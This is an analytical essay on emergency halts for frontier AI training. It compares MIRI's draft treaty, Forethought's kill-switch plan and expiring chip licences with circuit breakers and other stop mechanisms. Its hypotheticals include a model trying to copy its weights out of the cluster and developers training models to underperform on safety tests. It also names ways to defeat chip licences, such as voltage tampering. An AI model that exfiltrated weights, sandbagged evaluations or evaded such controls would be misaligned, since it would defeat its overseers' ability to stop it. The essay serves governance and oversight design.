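### China's four-day experiment

China's rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon and again on Thursday, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

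The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second would end trading until the next day. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell therefore had a strong reason to do it at once. In the United States the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second brings only another 15-minute pause.

Traders may also rush to sell before the first halt. Suppose an index is down 4% and trading will stop at 5%. An investor who might need cash later that day sells now, fearing that trading will have stopped in ten minutes. If enough investors do the same, they push the index down to 5% and cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

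### Did American traders rush to sell?

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, looked for a magnet effect in detailed records of trades and price offers from March 2020. It found the opposite, with traders tending to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt. On average, selling pressure eased and prices settled after trading resumed.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares how trading changed with and without the halts, and finds more mixed effects. Just after reopening, prices swung more and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. But investors also traded more, and especially bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to steady the market overall.

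The American evidence against a magnet effect is weaker than it looks, because the federation represents the businesses that operate the halts and there were only four halts to study. Three of them came at or shortly after the opening of trading, according to Pro Trader Dashboard's *Circuit Breakers Explained*, so traders had little time to see the threshold approaching. The fourth came later in the day on 18 March, after prices had fallen 7%.

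China's experience doesn't settle the question either, because prices were falling for other reasons and might have reached 7% without the rule. But the speed of the second fall on both days suggests that the narrow gap made the falls worse. A magnet effect is probably most likely when people can see a halt coming, expect it to last and have time to act before it starts.

### Delegation without a shared court

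The Single Resolution Board could act first and defend its decision later because everyone involved was subject to the same legal system. Spain's authority had to carry out the scheme, and investors could challenge it in courts whose rulings bound the Board, the Commission and Spain. The United States and China would have no such court if they shared a training run. A Chinese data centre might not obey an American official's order to halt, and if the order was wrong, China might not get a fair hearing.

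The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan are friendlier, but only Germany and the Netherlands belong to the EU. The founders could set up an arbitration panel and pay into a compensation fund before training begins, so that a country harmed by a false halt would not have to sue. An arrangement between rivals would have to rely less on compensation and more on short halts that expire automatically. It would also need a way to stop the chips even if the host country refused to comply.

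Stock exchanges need less trust, because anyone can check the index. But they too have a regulator that can punish them for staying open. Two rival governments could agree on a measurement and still have nobody to punish the one that ignored it.

### Staying just under the line

When the threshold for a halt is known, traders who fear a halt may bring it on by selling, whereas AI developers would try to stay below the threshold. Developers also have more control over their measurements than traders have over an index. If a treaty halted any run that used more than a set amount of computing, a developer could stop just below that amount or split the work into two runs. If the threshold was a score on a hacking test, the developer could train the model to do slightly worse on that test without making it much safer.

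Members might also rush to act before a halt they see coming. Suppose training must halt at a score of 70, and a model's weekly scores are 58, 63 and 67. A member that expects a long halt has perhaps a week to copy the weights and leave, or to push for a final burst of training. It would have less reason to do either if the first halt were short and the terms for restarting were already settled.

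Custodians could make the threshold harder to avoid by keeping its exact value secret. They might agree on a range of 60 to 70 and have a sealed device set the threshold within it. A developer who wanted to be sure of avoiding a halt would then have to stay below 60. A secret threshold would cause some halts that a fixed threshold of 70 would not, and every custodian would have to trust the device. Unannounced tests chosen by inspectors from several countries would also make it harder to train a model to get a particular score.

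## Two draft AI agreements and who could stop a run under them

No government has adopted devices like these for AI, but two published drafts are detailed enough to test. A draft treaty from November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge of limiting AI training everywhere. Forethought's January 2026 plan would set up a joint project with nine founding countries. Under either, someone might be able to stop a run within two hours of a warning. But the treaty would let the United States or China cancel the halt at once, and the joint plan has no rule on whether one leader may use the project's kill switches alone or who may restart the run.

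### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the first draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

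The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would not set up a joint project, and its limit would make Forethought's joint run illegal unless officials made an exception. The permitted runs would be short. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would reach 10²² calculations in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 of them would reach 10²⁴ in the same time.

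Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would set policy, and all its members would have to agree. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its members would be "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China. A Technical Body would monitor chips and training runs under a Director-General appointed by the Council. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions without a vote. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because an agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to approve each change.

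Before a monitored run could start, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. If monitoring later revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the Technical Body could use authority delegated to it in advance to order a pause until it considered the run safe.

### Whether one country could veto a pause

Each Council member can veto any decision by the Technical Body, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. It sets no deadline or waiting period for a veto and does not require a reason. The United States could cancel a pause at an American data centre minutes after hearing of it, and China could do the same at a Chinese one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country may not vote on whether to stop an inspection, but this draft has no such rule.

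The pause would presumably apply until a veto arrived. The commentary on the draft says that the Technical Body can decide quickly, though its decisions "must survive being vetoed". It is less clear what would happen after a veto. If restarting a run counted as starting one, both countries' inspectors would have to approve it again, and China's inspectors could keep an American run switched off even after Washington had vetoed the pause. Otherwise the veto would be enough to restart the chips.

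The veto could also prolong a false halt. The Technical Body decides when a paused run may continue, and either Council member could presumably veto that decision too. The treaty could fix both problems by protecting every pause from a veto for, say, 72 hours, then ending it unless the Technical Body issued a new order based on fresh evidence.

The Director-General has another power that may be harder to cancel. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the limits on training immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the whole Council approves it. For example, lowering the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ calculations would make a run due to use 5 × 10²³ illegal, and its host would have to halt it. The 30-day rule seems to protect such a change from an early veto, although the Council members' general right of veto has no stated exception. But the new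 limit would also stop every other run of that size in the world.

Neither country alone could dismiss the Director-General, because dismissal would require a unanimous Council vote. But a second four-year term would need both countries' approval, which might make a Director-General reluctant to offend either.

### When a government disputes the alarm

A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can send it a query. The other government must acknowledge the query within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues accept that even five may be too long. A week-long run on 1,600 chips would be about two-thirds finished by the time the answer arrived.

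The Council can also order a surprise inspection, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours. But the order also requires the Council to be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

As a last resort, the draft allows a member to sabotage or bomb a data centre if there is credible evidence that someone is using it to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days partly so that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. If a country vetoed a pause, a frightened rival would have less reason to wait.

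### Nine leaders with access to a kill switch

Forethought's plan, by the philosopher William MacAskill, is much closer to split custody. It does not specify whether the leader of one founding country may use the kill switches alone, whether a switch works at every site, or whether it disables the chips permanently or only cuts the power. MacAskill also drafted a treaty to put the plan into effect, but the draft does not mention the switches.

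The switches are meant to guard against an American seizure of the data centres, so they would be useless if the United States had to agree to their use. The simplest reading is that any one leader may use a switch. New Zealand could then stop the whole project, even though it would hold only about 2% of the votes if the eight smaller founders divided their share equally.

That would give each of the nine governments a standing veto over the run. If each had an independent 5% chance of acting on an imagined danger, the chance of a false halt would be about 37%. Requiring three leaders to act together would prevent lone vetoes and still allow a halt without American consent, because the run would need the support of seven of the nine to continue. MacAskill may have had something like this in mind, and he expects many of the plan's details to be wrong.

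### How the switches fit with the 52% vote

Most of the project's decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52%. MacAskill chose this split partly to make the project acceptable to Washington and partly to speed up decisions. The other eight founders would together hold 15%. The remaining third would go to countries that follow the project's rules and to later investors.

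Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The list of major decisions does not mention halting or restarting a run, but it does include "enforcement" of the project's agreements, which might cover both. If enforcement does not cover them, the United States could order a halt, refuse one, or vote to restart a run that another leader had just stopped.

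The plan does not settle whether a vote could override a switch. If so, the switches could not stop the American takeover they are meant to prevent. Otherwise, any leader could end the project. The encrypted weights might resolve this conflict. If restarting a run required unlocking a saved copy of the weights, six of the nine founders would have to agree. One leader could then stop the run, but neither that leader nor the United States could decide alone when it resumed. The plan does not specify whether a restart would require unlocking.

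The United States might even gain control of the major decisions. Companies can buy some of the last 23% of the shares, but these carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would still need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but MacAskill's treaty text omits that rule.

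### An alarm at 02:00 on a Saturday

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday in Virginia, an automatic test finds that a model in training has tried to copy its weights out of the cluster. It is mid-afternoon in Beijing and Tokyo. The tables separate what each draft specifies from what has to be assumed. All the times are invented.

Under MIRI's treaty, the model is in a monitored run at an American data centre.

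| Time | Event | In the draft | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The test result appears | The Technical Body may monitor the run and request saved copies of the model | It tests those copies automatically at night |
| 02:30 | An inspector alerts the Technical Body | Verification at the site is continuous and may include inspectors | Someone is on duty at both ends |
| 03:30 | The Technical Body orders a pause | It has the power to do so | One official can sign the order, and takes an hour to decide |
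| 03:45 | The chips stop | There is no deadline for obeying | The operator obeys at once |
| 04:00 | The United States vetoes the pause | Either Council member may do so at any time | The right official is awake, and the veto restarts the chips |

Under Forethought's plan, the same thing happens in the project's main run, which is spread over several countries.

| Time | Event | In the plan | Assumed |
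|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The test result appears | Nothing on who tests the model during training | The company building it does so |
| 02:30 | The company alerts all nine founders | No duty to alert them | The company tells them promptly, on an agreed hotline |
| 03:30 | One leader uses a kill switch | Every founder's leader has access | A leader may act alone and from a distance |
| 03:35 | The chips stop | The data centres have kill switches | One switch works at every site |
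| 09:00 | The United States votes to restart the run | It has 52% of the votes, and most decisions need a simple majority | The vote overrides the switch |

The halt takes an hour and 45 minutes under the treaty and an hour and 35 minutes under the joint plan. Both times are far faster than anything the Security Council or the IAEA Board has managed, but they depend mostly on the assumptions. The drafts provide the power to stop a run, or at least a switch for stopping it, but they don't provide night staff, a duty to share the alarm, or a deadline for obeying an order to stop.

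The most doubtful assumption is the hour allowed for thought. An inspector in Virginia could dismiss the alarm, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, and then nobody would wake the Director-General. The nine founders have an advantage because their time zones run from Washington to Wellington, so at least one leader would be awake at any hour, though that leader might know the least about the run.

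If the United States believed the alarm was false, the two drafts would lead to different kinds of deadlock. Under the treaty, China could send a query at 04:00, after the veto. The United States would have to acknowledge it by 16:00 on Sunday and answer by 04:00 on Thursday, and training could continue in the meantime. Under the joint plan, the leader who had stopped the run could use the switch again at 09:05, after the American vote, so the run might stop and start all weekend.

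The joint plan is also weak against a host government that wants to seize the chips. Half of them would be on American soil, and a government planning to seize them could disconnect the switches first. Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options that they left out of their own treaty to keep deterrence to a minimum. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing permission.

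### Why MIRI would rather not rely on an emergency halt

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop well before a model becomes dangerous rather than rely on an emergency pause, because nobody can reliably predict when that point will come and a halt does not remove a model that already exists. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can forecast that before training, so they limit the number of calculations used in training instead.

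This is a strong argument for a cap, but a cap doesn't remove the need for a fast halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ calculations could produce a model that would need nine times as many today. The draft tries to prevent this by banning some AI research, but such a ban is hard to police. If some of the banned research continued, the permitted runs would become more dangerous, and the Technical Body would need its power to pause them.

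The cap also has major drawbacks. It might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and intrusively monitoring chips and researchers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the whole approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Scher and colleagues try to address that worry by including China from the start and enforcing the treaty on countries that stay out.

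MacAskill instead values the ability to pause in case AI begins improving itself rapidly. A project with no close rival could then stop without losing its lead, and he thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. He concedes that a project run by many governments could be slow and bureaucratic, and that secrets would be harder to keep. Access to the switches would also be harder to protect, and anyone who stole one leader's access could stop the run.

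### Agreements written before a crisis

Neither draft can stop a run until governments sign it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will sign in normal times. They argue that the United States has little reason to let a treaty restrain its AI industry, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. MIRI's treaty would require such access, because developers would have to show the Technical Body all their code and data and give it saved copies of the model on request.

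A crisis could change this quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance, with red lines for unacceptable risks. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that responses work best when they can use existing institutions.

A ready-made treaty would shorten the negotiations after a disaster, but it would not help stop the training run that caused it. Some of their other proposals would save time during the emergency itself. They want tested procedures for shutting down models, national AI institutes with a formal role in a crisis, domestic emergency powers that apply once a preset trigger is met, and private channels between governments like the Cold War hotlines. Governments could set up most of these without a treaty.

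The first weeks of such a crisis, which some call *the scramble*, would leave little time to build anything new. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that there will be no multiyear process to set up an expert bureaucracy, and that governments will have to work with what they have. This is a serious objection to MIRI's treaty, which needs a new Technical Body and gives countries 120 days just to find their larger chip clusters and bring them into declared sites. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the treaty all at once, and suggests starting with small steps, such as secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs.

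One of those steps is under way. Amodei noted in November 2026 that the White House had moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the Saturday example, a hotline could bring the news to Beijing by 02:30, but it would not give anyone there the power to stop an American run.

### Stopping at planned checkpoints

An emergency halt interrupts a training run. At a capability checkpoint, which is planned in advance, developers test the model and continue only if its safeguards are adequate for what it can do. Earlier proposals used the same principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described "if-then commitments", under which a developer would delay its work if a model gained a dangerous ability before the safeguards were ready. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause when a model fails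 the tests.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. The evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees, and would examine the training process as well as the finished model. That could shorten the time it takes to recognise a danger, because independent evaluators would already be familiar with the training run when someone raised an alarm. But Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training, so a checkpoint at which the chips stopped would be a stricter measure.

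Under the stricter version, the chips would stay off if the countries sharing a run could not agree. This is a large advantage because nobody would have to contact a president urgently or press a switch, and a government with doubts could withhold its approval without accusing a partner of anything.

The time lost to testing depends on how often the run stops. Suppose a 100-day run stops for a six-hour test every ten days. The nine stops add 54 hours, or just over 2% of the schedule. If a danger appears at a random moment, the next test is five days away on average. Daily tests would cut that average to 12 hours but make the run about a quarter longer. Even daily tests would be too slow for the Saturday alarm, so custodians would still need someone who could order a halt between tests.

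They would also have to decide how many approvals a run needs to continue. Requiring all nine founders to approve would give each a veto at every checkpoint, while requiring only six would let any four keep the chips off by withholding approval.

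## AI chips that stop unless permission is renewed

Custodians could also build the need for regular approval into the chips. Each chip would run only while it held a valid licence signed by enough custodians, so a halt would need no order or switch. If licences lasted one hour, training would stop within an hour of enough custodians refusing to renew them. But a review in April 2026 found no prototype controlled by several parties, and published estimates for getting such features into most advanced chips range from about four to eight years.

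### How a chip would check its licence

A chip's owner controls which messages reach it, and so can block a remote signal telling it to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to make it depend on a permission that expires. The American think tank CNAS (2024) had already sketched a security module that would block a chip without an up-to-date "operating license".

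Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed circuit design. With several custodians signing instead of one authority, it would work like this:

1. The chip generates a new random number and sends it to the custodians.
2. Custodians who want the run to continue sign the number with private keys that only they hold.
3. The chip checks the signatures against matching public keys, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
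4. If enough signatures are valid, the chip adds a set amount to its computing allowance.
5. Each calculation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of copies of this circuit in every chip, each controlling some small but essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

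Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a different design, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". It puts a small separate processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This processor monitors the data going in and out of the chip, so it can enforce more complicated rules than a licence can. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a k-of-n check for updates to the processor's software. The processor accepts an update once k different recognised signers have signed it. The same check would work for licences.

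A licence can expire at a set time, which requires a secure clock, or after a set number of calculations. With a calculation limit, if custodians grant a day's worth every day and the chips stand idle for three days, the operator has saved up three days' worth of calculations that nobody can take back. An expiry time prevents this, so it is the better choice for emergencies.

### Two refusals and a 24-hour licence

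Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and needs signatures from four of five custodians. If two custodians refuse to sign, the licence can't be renewed, and the training run stops when it expires. That takes at most 24 hours, or 12 on average if the refusal comes at a random moment.

No custodian can stop the run alone, but the country with the most chips cannot keep it going if two others refuse to sign. Under such a licence, the American 52% vote in Forethought's plan could not by itself restart a run after a founder had used a kill switch, because the chips would still need signatures.

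Twelve hours is still a long time in an emergency, because the model in the Saturday example could spend it trying to copy its weights out of the cluster. The wait would be longer if custodians signed early to allow for technical problems. If they signed each licence six hours before the old one ran out, a refusal would take between 6 and 30 hours to stop the chips, or 18 on average.

### What a one-hour licence costs

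A one-hour licence cuts the average wait to 30 minutes, but a 100-day run then needs 2,400 renewals instead of 100, and any of them could fail. Suppose each custodian's office independently misses 1% of renewals because of an outage. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the run stops if at least two offices miss the same renewal. For each renewal, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.1%.

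| Licence period | Longest wait after a refusal | Average wait | Expected false halts in 100 days, 4-of-5 | Expected false halts in 100 days, 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 168 hours | 84 hours | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.4 | 118 |

If each false halt takes three hours to check and restart, a project with one-hour licences would lose about seven hours under 4-of-5 and nearly 15 days under 5-of-5.

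These figures hold only if offices fail independently. A fault that cut the cluster off from all five offices would stop the run under either rule. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. A courier would be too slow to renew a one-hour licence.

Short licences also require a huge number of signatures. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security circuits each, and every circuit needs its own licence. To renew them hourly, each custodian would have to produce about 280,000 signatures a second. With a single security processor per chip, that falls to about 280 a second, which is much more practical.

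Either way, computers would have to do the signing. This weakens the scheme's main attraction, which is that a run stops if nobody acts. If a custodian's computer signs automatically, it will keep renewing permission while the officials are asleep, and someone has to intervene to stop the run. Custodians could require an official to confirm every few hours, but after hundreds of uneventful confirmations the official might stop looking at the evidence.

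### When a custodian does not sign

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, lists unresponsive custodians as an open problem. If four of five custodians must sign to renew permission, a training run can continue with one missing, but only if all the others sign. If an earthquake took one custodian's office offline for a week, any of the other four could block renewal that week by refusing to sign.

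Each custodian could keep a second signing office in another country in case the first goes offline. This would be safer than having the treaty lower the requirement to three signatures whenever an office is offline, because the other custodians might then exclude an awkward partner by claiming they could not reach it.

A custodian may also withhold its signature to extract concessions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that this would be especially dangerous if the custodian had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running. The paper proposes letting one signatory, or a majority, extend the existing permission while negotiations continue.

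Such an extension would undermine an emergency halt. If any one of five custodians could extend a licence, the run would stop only if all five refused. If an extension needed three signatures, stopping the run would take three refusals, even if a new licence needed four. Custodians should therefore set the number of signatures needed for an extension as carefully as the number for a new licence.

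Chips could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest a restricted mode that would still allow small clusters or pre-approved work. Custodians might be more willing to withhold a signature if hospitals or researchers sharing the chips could keep working. But a dangerous model that had already been trained could still do harm on a small cluster, so the chips used for the shared run should stop completely.

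### Computing limits and safety tests

A chip can also stop at a fixed limit without anyone withholding a signature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a regulator or treaty body that would set computing quotas. Operators who used up their quota would have to apply for more. Custodians of a shared training run could, for example, approve it in ten instalments, and the chips would stop after each one unless the custodians had approved the next.

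The chips would need to keep an accurate shared count of their calculations, which is difficult because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but if the first chip adds the incoming total to its own, it gets 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. When new data arrives, the chip keeps the higher of the old and new counts for each contributor. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they exchange in training.

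A developer could try to reset the count by saving the model and loading it into a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has checked where it came from or recorded it at least three months earlier. Reaching ten times the limit through repeated restarts would then take about two and a half years.

A computing limit is easy to define, but it does not detect danger. It would have stopped the run in the Saturday example only if the run had happened to reach the limit that night. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues therefore also propose automated safety tests at regular intervals. The chips would stop training if nobody ran the test or if the model scored above a set threshold for dangerous abilities. The test would not require the developer to reveal the model or the testers to reveal their questions. But the paper accepts that nobody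 can reliably prevent developers from training a model to do badly on such tests.

### Who could change the limit

These limits protect the custodians only if the developer cannot raise them alone. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key for signing licences is the real authority. The same is true of whoever holds the keys that authorise changes to a limit.

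Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for larger changes. A modest majority could adjust a number within an agreed range, while rewriting the whole system would take a supermajority. Updates that change who may approve later updates should need the most signatures, because a group that won one such vote could shut the others out for good.

The simplest arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* requires every signatory to approve a new rule. This prevents a group of countries from slowing a rival's chips, but the limit can then be lowered only if the least worried signatory agrees. For an emergency, it would be better if lowering the limit took fewer approvals than raising it. If four of five custodians must sign to renew permission, two can already stop the run by refusing, so letting the same two lower the limit would give them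 little extra power. Raising the limit could still require four signatures.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty control of training gets the lowest rating. Besides the problem of the silent signatory, Ansari notes that nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or how much delay the signatures would add. Ansari rates off-switches and calculation counters built into chips one step higher, as still needing research and development.

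Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that widespread use would take another four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the features to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Neither estimate includes the time governments would need to agree on who signs.

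A joint project could move faster by filling its own data centres with the first new chips. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips will stay in use for a long time. A country that left the project with a copy of the weights could continue on the older chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them, which would make the copy useless on ordinary hardware.

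Researchers have demonstrated some of the parts since Ansari's review. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that disables or slows a chip when a trusted monitor sends a coded signal, and verified it in the design code of two graphics processors. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits that slow a chip by restricting its access to memory. They leave open who should be allowed to trigger the circuits.

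Chip companies have also begun to check their products remotely. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told newer cloud companies outside the United States to install software that checks where their chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system already covers more than 100,000 chips, which shows that a manufacturer can run remote checks on a large scale. However, a location check is much simpler than a licence that several governments have to sign.

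Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update, which changes the basic software built into a chip, might add licences to existing chips much sooner. They warn that someone with physical access could defeat the licensing, for instance by disturbing a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature. This is a serious weakness if the country hosting the chips wants to keep them running.

A government might try to get around the licence even on purpose-built chips. Ansari thinks that a state could alter the circuits of a few chips but not of thousands, and that a hidden flaw added during manufacture is the greater danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes inspecting a random one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If 1,000 chips had been altered, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. If 10,000 had been altered,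 it almost certainly would, but in either case the inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw.

### What custodians could use today

Until such chips exist, people could do the same job. Ansari rates on-site inspection as usable now, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The five custodians could post a mixed team at every site and each send it a signed message every hour. If fewer than four did so in any hour, the team would save a copy of the weights and shut down the chips.

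Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, so nine sites would need about 90. That is a small expense for a project of this size. The teams could rehearse and time the shutdown before training began.

The team could cut either the network links or the power. Cutting the links would stall a training run whose sites must stay in sync within seconds, but it would not stall a run whose sites can train alone. Switching off the power inside the building would stop the chips under any design, as long as the team also controlled the backup supply.

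The main weakness is that the host government could send police to remove the team. A live video feed would at least alert every custodian, and the teams in other countries could then shut down their own sites. That would stop the whole training run if the run needed every site. Otherwise, the host could keep training on its own chips, and only a licence built into those chips could stop the training.

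## What the cases share and where they differ

The table starts with measures that go ahead unless somebody stops them and ends with those that need a fresh decision each time.

| Case | Who can start the measure | What happens if nobody votes | Time to decide | Time to take effect | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's beam interlock | Any of 189 inputs | The beam stops | None on the day | About 0.27 milliseconds | Routinely |
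| US stock market circuit breaker | A 7% fall in the index | Trading stops | None on the day | At once | Four times in March 2020 |
| Expiring chip licences | Enough custodians to block renewal | The chips stop | None beyond refusing to sign | Up to the length of the licence | Not yet built |
| EU bank resolution | The Single Resolution Board | It goes ahead if the European Commission endorses it | Up to 32 hours | Overnight | Seldom; Banco Popular in 2017 |
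| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member country | The inspection goes ahead | 12 hours | Up to 5 days | No reported use |
| Snapback of UN sanctions on Iran | A country in the nuclear deal | The sanctions return | 30 days | At once, but Russia and China reject them | Once, in 2025 |
| Oil sharing after a 7% loss | The IEA's staff | Sharing goes ahead | Up to 8 days | Up to 15 more days | Never |
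| Joint release of oil reserves | The IEA's executive director | It can go ahead if nobody objects in time | 4 to 168 days | Days to months | In five crises |
| Pause under MIRI's draft treaty | The Technical Body | The pause stands | No deadline | No deadline | Draft only |
| Kill switches in Forethought's plan | Perhaps any founder's leader | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Draft only |
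| US export-control letter | The Commerce Department | No vote needed | About a day | Under 5 hours | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's halt | The company | No vote needed | 23 days from the June alert | Same day for the tests, 5 days for training | July 2026 |
| UN Security Council | Any member can call a meeting | Nothing | 27 hours for a demand, 4 days for a trade ban | Depends on each government | Often |
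| UN General Assembly emergency session | Nine Council members or a majority of UN members | Nothing | 6 days over Ukraine | It can only recommend | Ukraine, 2022 |
| IAEA referral to the Security Council | Any Board member can call a session | Nothing | 51 days to about 7 years | Depends on the Council | North Korea and Iran |
| CERN Council | Member governments | Nothing | 12 days over Ukraine | Same day for the first step | 2022 |
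| Test-ban inspection | Any member country | No inspection | 96 hours | Not tested | Treaty not in force |

The quickest stops were triggered by conditions people had set long in advance. CERN's engineers and the American stock exchanges did not have to decide on the day whether to stop, and they controlled what they were stopping. The Single Resolution Board did not own Banco Popular, but courts could make everyone involved comply. Iraq, North Korea and Russia answered to no such court, and they ignored the demands of the UN and the IAEA, however quickly those demands came.

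A rule that favours action may still go unused. Challenge inspections for chemical weapons and oil sharing would both go ahead unless a large majority objected, but neither has ever happened, probably because someone must first accuse a partner or declare that all members must give up oil. When a sensor or a stock index triggers a stop, nobody has to take the blame for it.

### Voting rules

Voting rules alone do not explain how fast these bodies acted. The Security Council, where five countries have a veto, responded to the invasion of South Korea in 27 hours, while the IAEA Board, where no country has one, took years over Iran. The comparison is loose, since an invasion is much easier to recognise than a hidden nuclear programme.

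A closer comparison comes from *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* (Hardt, 2013), which timed 70 peace operations that four regional organisations began between 1991 and 2009. Every member had a veto in all four, so the voting rule can't explain why the African Union took an average of 3.84 months to start an operation and the European Union took 6.17.

EU laws provide evidence on the other side, because the EU has used different voting rules for different laws. Golub (2007) found that qualified majority voting, which lets a large majority outvote the rest, sped up the most important types of EU legislation. It also found that admitting new members sped them up, which counts against the idea that fewer governments decide faster, the reasoning behind MIRI's two-country Executive Council.

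Majority voting probably helps when most governments want to act and one or two would block them. It does little when most governments are hesitant, as they were on the IAEA Board. Custodians will probably face both situations, so removing vetoes would help them only some of the time.

### Agreement among powerful members

The Security Council's record fits the simpler explanation that it acts quickly when its permanent members agree. But this is easy to say afterwards about any fast decision, so a fair test needs a measure of their disagreement taken from outside the crisis.

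Binder and Golub used countries' votes in the General Assembly to measure disagreement among the permanent members, and studied how soon civil conflicts reached the Council's agenda. In one of their main models, a fairly large increase in disagreement (one standard deviation) cut the rate at which conflicts reached the agenda by 33% to 60% during the first 18 days. After that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also faded in most of the other models, within three and a half months at most. This is a problem for an AI halt, because disagreement slowed the Council most in the early days, when it would need to act in an emergency.

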